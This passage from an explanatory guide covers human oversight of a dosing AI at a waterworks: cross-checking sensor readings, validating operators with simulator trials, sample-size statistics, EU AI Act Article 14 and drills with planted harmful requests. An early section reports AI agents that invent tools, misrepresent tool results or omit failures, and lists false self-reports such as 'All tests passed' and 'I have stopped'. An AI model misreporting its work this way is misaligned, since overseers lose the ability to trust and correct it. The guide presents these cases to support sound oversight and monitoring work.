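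An intruder can also exploit the operator's caution. Repeated false signs of danger might keep the reservoir valve closed until the town runs out of water, or persuade the operator to switch off the comparison, as the pilots switched off their warning systems. Two or three sources with separate paths are therefore more useful than five that share a path. When the valve can reopen depends on the bench test, so a false reading on the screen cannot keep it closed.

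### An agent's report of its own work

An AI agent's account of its work can be wrong even without an intruder. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools, use real tools with the wrong settings or misrepresent what a tool returned. They cite research in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made such errors worse. When several agents work together, one may fail to pass on information another needs, so the final report can omit a failure that the agent writing it never learned about.

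The user should therefore treat the report as a claim and take the system's state from records and controls outside the agent.

| Agent's report | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| "All tests passed." | The test server's results, including how many tests ran and whether the agent changed any |
| "I only read the customer records." | The database's own log of what the agent's account read, changed or copied |
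| "I have no internet access." | The firewall's rules and traffic, and a connection test |
| "I have stopped." | The list of running programs, and whether the agent's account can still log in |

If the agent can edit the log or change its own permissions, these records are little more reliable than its own report. The software that carries out the agent's requests should write the log, and a different account should store it. Each entry needs a sequence number so that a gap reveals a missing entry, and a regular signal should confirm that logging is still running.

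An action that bypasses the logging software leaves no entry, so permissions have to block any route around that software. A log may also record that the agent sent a file but not whether the user wanted it sent. Having a second copy of the same model check the work helps somewhat, but the copy may make the same mistake or accept the same misleading text.

### Three readings at the works

At four in the morning, the AI's summary reads "Chlorine dose 2.0 mg per litre. Outlet reading 0.8. No alarms." The main screen shows the same figures. The river water normally uses up about 1.2 mg per litre of the dose, so the operator would expect an outlet reading of 0.8. The engineer has ordered the independent chlorine sensor, but nobody has installed it yet.

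The operator takes the routine sample from the outlet, and ten minutes later the bench test shows 1.8. The operator closes the reservoir valve, checks by eye that it has moved, and goes to the chlorine pump. The dial reads 5 litres an hour, but at the present flow a dose of 2.0 needs 10.

| Source | Reading | Chlorine dose this implies | When the pump gave that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's summary | 0.8 mg per litre at the outlet | 2.0 mg per litre | Unknown, because the reading may be old or false |
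| Hand sample | 1.8 mg per litre at the outlet | About 3.0 mg per litre | 03:20 |
| Dial on the pump | 5 litres an hour | 1.0 mg per litre | 04:13 |

The sample shows too much chlorine and the pump is delivering too little because the sample and the dial describe different times. The pump was running too fast at 03:20 and has since slowed to half its proper rate. The river water will use up all the chlorine in a dose of 1.0, so water with no protection against bacteria is now moving through the tank. An operator who compared only the two readings might think that one must be wrong, or that the summary, which lies between them, was a sensible compromise.

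The AI's summary may accurately report its inputs even when the display is false, because the AI and the display read the same sensors. Asking the AI to check its answer would only make it reread the same data. The monitor raises no alarm because it uses that data too.

At 04:15, the operator switches the pump to manual, which disconnects it from its controller, and sets it to 10 litres an hour. To check the dial, the operator times the pump as it empties a one-litre measuring tube, which should take six minutes. The AI is still using the network's readings to set the coagulant dose, so the operator cuts the AI off, tests the river water and sets the fallback's ratio. The operator also disconnects the supplier's link, calls the on-call analyst from a mobile phone and leaves the AI's computer untouched.

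Water with the corrected dose reaches the outlet at 04:55. The operator tests it then and again ten minutes later, and the second result is ready at 05:15. If both results are normal, the valve can reopen after a little over an hour, long before the stored water runs out. The chlorine pump stays on manual until the analyst and the engineer know why it changed speed.

The works was lucky that a routine test was due. With a test every four hours, a false normal reading that began just after one test could go unnoticed until the next, and the reservoir would be taking in undisinfected water for most of that time. Testing every hour would shorten the gap but take ten minutes of each hour. The engineer instead installs the independent sensor earlier than planned and adds a lamp to its meter that lights when the chlorine leaves its normal range. The bench test stays at every four hours and now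 also checks the meter.

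## Testing whether operators can do it

The procedure for conflicting readings protects the town only if a tired operator sees the lamp on the chlorine meter, closes the valve before investigating and rings the right person. The engineer cannot establish that by rereading the procedure or testing the AI alone. The National Academies committee describes an AI system that, in controlled tests, detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons discovered only in the field. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists testing people and AI together as one of four guardrails.

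### From a walkthrough to daily use

Changes are cheapest at the start, so testing begins with sketches and adds realism in stages:

1. Walkthrough: an operator goes through a scenario with drawings of the screens and explains at each step what they would look at and do. This can reveal missing information, such as the dose the fallback will apply. It cannot show whether the operator would notice an alarm, because the engineer has just pointed to it.
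2. Early usability tests: about five operators try a rough version of the screen. The engineer fixes what confuses them and tries again.
3. Simulator trials with injected failures: a computer model of the river, tanks and pumps feeds the real screens, and the engineer introduces faults without warning.
4. Full validation: operators who had no part in the design use the finished screens and procedures, with the normal number of people on shift. The engineer fixes the pass marks beforehand.
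5. Monitoring in use: the engineer watches for signs that performance is slipping once the system is running.

The simulator has to keep the real delays. Compressing the two-hour coagulant delay into five minutes would remove the time when an operator gets distracted or forgets what they changed.

### What nuclear and medical regulators require

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)* to judge control-room designs. The latest version is Revision 3, from 2012. A companion guideline on displays and controls by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refers to it. So does NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), which lets staff concentrate on the riskiest human actions when they review new types of reactor, some of which may need few operators or none.

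For the final validation, NRC expects the following from a company applying for a licence:

- Testers: nobody who worked on the design.
- Participants: people like those who will do the job, such as licensed operators, and not trainers or engineers. The company should leave out anyone who took part in earlier tests, and should not pick its best crews.
- Preparation: training until performance stops improving, but no rehearsal of the test scenarios.
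- Scenarios: failures of sensors, automation and displays, sudden jumps from quiet to busy periods and, where possible, night-shift fatigue. Some should try to provoke mistakes, to see whether operators recover. The company should not favour scenarios that it expects to go well.
- Criteria: a stated pass mark for each measure that decides the result, with a margin because performance in service may vary more than in a test.

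Manufacturers of medical devices follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard published in 2015 and amended in 2020. It separates formative evaluation, which helps designers improve a device, from summative evaluation, which checks the finished one. In 2016 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to include at least 15 participants from each group of users in the final test. If nurses and patients will both use an infusion pump, that means at least 15 of each. Participants carry out the critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and testers then ask them about every error and near miss.

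FDA sets no minimum success rate for participants. The manufacturer has to find out why each error happened and whether a better design would prevent it. A security control needs both this analysis and a pass mark, because an intruder can deliberately create the situation in which the one operator failed.

### What to measure

The most important results when testing a security control are how long the operator takes to notice the problem, whether their first action is correct, and whether they correctly name who makes the next decision.

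The time to notice runs from when the evidence appears until the operator says or does something that depends on it. Eye tracking can't replace this measure, because people can look at a display without noticing a change, as some of Sarter and Woods's pilots did. The tester writes down the correct first action before the trial, because almost any action is easy to justify afterwards. To check the third result, the tester notes whom the operator calls and asks the operator a question such as "Who decides whether to order tankers?"

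Other measures help to explain a failure. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks what is happening. The tester compares the answers with the true state. In *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), a study of nuclear operation, researchers asked participants for the approximate range of important readings, the state of lamps and valves, and the location of the fault. At the works, the questions might be:

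- Perceiving: "Which mode is the AI in, and how old is the cloudiness reading?"
- Understanding: "Is the river getting dirtier, or is the sensor wrong?"
- Foreseeing: "What will the coagulant dose be in half an hour if you do nothing?"

Testers can also ask questions while the task continues, a method called real-time probes. One version, SPAM, leaves the displays visible and records how long the operator takes to answer. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, examined 243 studies and put sensitivity at 94 per cent for SAGAT, 73 per cent for real-time probes and 64 per cent for SPAM. SPAM also interfered with the task in 40 per cent of the studies. Endsley invented SAGAT, so her comparison deserves an independent check. She did not find that freezing disrupted performance, but a question about the mode may still remind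 an operator to look at it. The engineer at the works therefore runs the timed trials first and asks the questions in separate runs.

Self-ratings are easier to collect. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate the demands of the situation, the attention they could supply and how well they understood it. The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply. But people cannot rate their awareness of something they missed. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a direct comparison in which SAGAT measured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART was more closely related to their confidence. It also cites an analysis of ratings by licensed control-room operators in which the demand and supply scores grouped with workload and only the understanding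 score did not.

Wang and colleagues used SART with 18 students and research staff who watched simulated self-driving vehicles and drones. A vest that vibrated to indicate a hazard's direction raised participants' ratings of their own awareness without raising their workload. Those ratings show that participants felt better informed, which is weaker evidence than a count of the hazards they located correctly.

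The usual scale for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. A high score suggests that an operator who passed the test had little capacity to spare. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, a nuclear simulator study, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues found that heart and brain measurements can detect effects that ratings miss. A waterworks is unlikely to attach sensors to its operators, but it can measure their workload by phoning them with a routine question during a trial and timing the answer.

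### Whether awareness scores predict performance

Endsley's review reported that awareness scores predicted performance well. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed 38 of the papers behind that claim. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, which left out about half of those reported. With all 241 correlations included, the average was 0.29, compared with 0.46 from Endsley's figures, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

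Endsley had also counted a paper as a full success if it contained one significant correlation, however many others it reported. She reasoned that not every aspect of awareness bears on every measure of performance. That is plausible, but as Bakdash and colleagues object, she decided which aspects were relevant by looking at the results. A typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29 and the three tests are independent, such a paper has about a four in five chance of at least one significant result. Nearly every paper would then seem to support the theory, even though most single tests would fail to detect the relation.

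Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance. Differences in awareness scores therefore account for about 7 per cent (0.26 squared) of the differences in performance. Individual results varied widely, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the relation as moderately positive. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, tell military testers that higher awareness goes with better performance and fewer errors. This is true on average, but the link is too weak and variable to infer a good response from a good awareness score.

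Operators' awareness scores can differ from their performance for ordinary reasons. An operator may understand the plant perfectly but lack the time or authority to act, or may reach safety by following a symptom-based procedure without knowing what has gone wrong. A tester may also ask about facts that don't affect the task. When operators close the valve late, the engineer at the works therefore uses SAGAT to find out why, and never passes the design because they scored well.

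### What fifteen participants can show

If a confusing label misleads one operator in ten, a test with 15 participants has a 79 per cent chance of showing the problem at least once. The chance that all 15 avoid the mistake is 0.9 to the power of 15, or 21 per cent. FDA's minimum draws on a 2003 study in which Laura Faulkner had 60 people use a timesheet program. Random groups of 15 found 97 per cent of the known problems on average, and no group found fewer than 90 per cent. This supports using 15 people to find common faults.

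A test with 15 participants gives much less support to a claim that a design is safe. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, the failure rate at which 15 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Getting the bound below 5 per cent takes 59 trials with no failures, or 93 with one.

| Participants | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 1 in 3 | Chance if it affects 1 in 10 | Chance if it affects 1 in 100 | Upper bound on the failure rate if nobody fails |
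|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 41% | 5% | 45% |
| 15 | Over 99% | 79% | 14% | 18% |
| 59 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 45% | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% | Just under 1% |

Five people are enough for an early usability test, which looks for obvious problems. Showing that operators respond correctly to even nine alarms in ten takes 29 successes in a row, and the trials have to be independent. If five operators do 12 runs each, there are 60 results, but they describe only those five people, who get better with practice.

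Rare events are also hard to test realistically, because a simulator session can't reproduce the effect of a year without an intruder. People who come in for a test expect trouble, so they will probably notice it sooner than they would at work. Long quiet runs, sessions with no fault and unannounced drills reduce this advantage but don't remove it.

Showing by testing that operators fail less than once in a thousand times would take 2,995 trials without a failure, more than any works could practically run. A protection that has to be that reliable should not depend on an operator alone. At the works, software closes the reservoir valve if the operator does not. If operators fail 18 per cent of the time and the software 1 per cent, both fail in about one case in 550, provided the failures are unrelated. The failures would be related if one false chlorine reading kept both the alarm and the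 software from responding, so the software needs its own sensor.

### Students and licensed crews

Students are much easier to recruit than licensed crews, but the dispute over the degree of automation arose partly because most of the experiments had used students. The NRC set up a test facility to find out how far simpler simulators and less experienced people can help. In *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) trained university students to act as reactor operators with simplified control panels. The students checked the state of equipment, watched readings for changes and operated controls on instruction.

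Watching for changes was the hardest task and produced the highest workload, whatever the screen type or the student's role. This matters for AI because supervising a reliable system is mostly watching for changes. Hughes and colleagues report that a later experiment, with formerly licensed operators and a full-scale simulator, further validated the findings.

The researchers did not ask the students to diagnose faults or do other tasks that need knowledge of a plant, which students lack. The results can therefore help a designer choose between two screens for spotting a change, but cannot show whether an experienced crew would recognise a false reading. At the works, office staff could test whether people can find the "Keep my dose" button, but only operators can test whether someone who knows the river would believe the AI's forecast.

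Watkins and colleagues used the same facility to compare automation that waits for consent with automation that goes ahead unless the operator objects. The more automatic version did not consistently reduce workload, and in some scenarios it increased time pressure, especially on simpler tasks. It sped up responses in some cases, but not on every task. How much people trusted automation before the experiment predicted how they used it, so a test group should include both enthusiasts and sceptics.

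Experience can also cause mistakes that a student would not make. Someone who has worked with one screen for ten years may reach for a control where it used to be. The NRC asks companies that modify a control room to test for such habits and to check that operators can switch between old and new equipment if both remain in use.

### Retesting after a new model version

The NRC expects a new validation when a modification changes what operators do, makes their tasks more demanding, or affects displays and procedures in a way that could harm performance. It may accept a minor change without one. This rule is hard to apply to a new version of an AI model because the screen and the procedure may stay the same while the AI's mistakes change.

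In a 2019 paper, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the person and the AI perform worse together if the new version errs where the old one was reliable. At the works, operators might know that the AI overdoses slightly after a dry spell. A new version that corrects this but underdoses in the first hour of a storm could be more accurate on average, but operators who relied on the old version in storms could miss the underdosing.

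Before installing each new version, the engineer runs it on several hundred recorded situations, including floods, muddy sensors and falsified readings, and compares where the errors occur as well as how many there are.

| What has changed | Test before use |
|---|---|
| Nothing that operators would notice, and no new kind of error | Recorded situations only |
| New errors, or different doses in familiar river conditions | A briefing, then the affected scenarios with operators |
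| A new mode, alarm, display or power for the AI | Full validation |

Recorded situations cannot cover everything the model might encounter. The National Academies committee found little research or guidance on testing people and AI together at the limits of what the AI can do, and recommended recording the AI's unexpected behaviour in use. The engineer adds each case to the collection. If most monthly versions need trials with operators, the works can accept a new version every quarter instead.

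### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In Europe, the law will require some of this work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act demands that providers design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must build in the necessary measures or identify those that the organisation using the system should put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

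- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

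These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The first group includes AI used as a safety component in water supply. Whether the dosing AI counts as one is a question for the company's lawyers, but the engineer has good reason to test as if it did.

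Article 14 sets no pass mark or number of participants, so a provider could claim to comply by supplying a stop button and a training course. Gaube and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three levels of success, each harder than the one before. At the first, people can take over when the AI fails. At the second, they can detect its errors. At the third, they work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. The engineer at the works tests for the first two levels and makes no claim about the third.

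### A test plan for the works

The five operators at the works helped with the walkthroughs and early tests, so they cannot take part in the final validation. The company brings in 15 operators from its other sites and trains them on the AI until their response times level off. They know this river less well than the regular staff, which may make the test slightly harder than the real job. Half the sessions start at 1 a.m., and each participant also works one long session in which nothing goes wrong.

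| Scenario | Correct first action and time limit | Owner of the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises the coagulant dose because of a muddy sensor | Start a bench test within 15 minutes of the alarm | Operator: whether to cut off the AI |
| AI raises the coagulant dose in a real flood | Start a bench test within 15 minutes of the alarm | Operator: whether to leave the AI in control |
| Chlorine solution at half strength | Close the reservoir valve within 8 minutes of the alarm | Engineer: whether to order another supply |
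| Main screen normal, lamp lit on the desk meter | Close the reservoir valve within 5 minutes | On-call analyst: whether it is an intrusion |
| One harmful approval request among 19 harmless ones | Refuse the harmful one | Operator: what dose to use instead |
| Supplier phones at midnight to report a faulty version | Cut off the AI within 5 minutes | Engineer, in the morning: whether to restore the old version |

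Two of the scenarios start with the same alarm but need opposite decisions about the AI, so an operator who always cuts it off will fail one of them. For the same reason, the engineer counts how many harmless requests each participant refuses. Participants have eight minutes to respond to weak chlorine, although the water takes twelve to reach the outlet, because operators may be slower in real life.

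The engineer first tries out the plan on two other people. Suppose one of them is outside cleaning a sensor when the lamp on the desk meter lights, and doesn't see it until 20 minutes later. Nobody had considered that someone away from the desk would miss the lamp, so the engineer adds a buzzer that is audible across the site before starting the validation.

All 15 participants must close the valve in time. If one fails, the engineer finds the cause, changes the design and repeats that scenario with new people. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 18 per cent, so the automatic closure stays. The engineer accepts 12 refusals out of 15 for the harmful request because the pump controllers limit the damage. Even then, the true refusal rate could be as low as 56 per cent, so refusal must never be the only protection against a dangerous dose.

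Validation shows only what people can do soon after training, so the engineer gives each operator two unannounced drills a year in addition to the regular ones, some of them at night. In one drill, the engineer turns on the desk meter's lamp when nothing is wrong. The operator should close the valve, which does no harm while the reservoir is full. A colleague in the control room can end the drill at once if a real problem arises.

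Between drills, the system's own records can show a decline. The engineer takes the first three months after validation as a baseline and looks for these changes:

| Sign of decline | Possible harmless cause | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Operators approve requests faster | The requests have become clearer | Compare the time taken with the ten minutes a bench test needs |
| Operators refuse fewer requests | The AI makes fewer mistakes | Plant harmful requests and count the refusals |
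| Operators change their own dose to match the AI's more often | The AI has become more accurate | Check which dose would have kept the water clear |
| Operators do the four-hourly bench test late | Other work has increased | Look at what else happened on those shifts |

If an operator approves a chlorine change in 40 seconds and the last bench test was three hours old, the operator cannot have run a new test. A single case proves little, but if the usual approval time falls from twelve minutes to two, operators have probably stopped testing.

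Refusals are harder to interpret because there are few of them. If operators normally refuse eight requests in a hundred, they will by chance refuse five or fewer in about 18 per cent of batches of that size. The engineer therefore plants one harmful request a fortnight, and the software discards the requested change whatever the operator decides. Operators know about the practice but not the dates, and managers may not use the results for pay or discipline. Even if operators refused all 26 requests planted in a year, they could still be missing up to 11 per cent of harmful requests.

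If operators miss two planted requests in a quarter, the system goes back to Advise while the engineer looks for the reason. The first remedy is to cut the number of requests or replace some with fixed limits, and the second is extra training. Operators repeat the approval scenario with the changed design before the AI gets its authority back.
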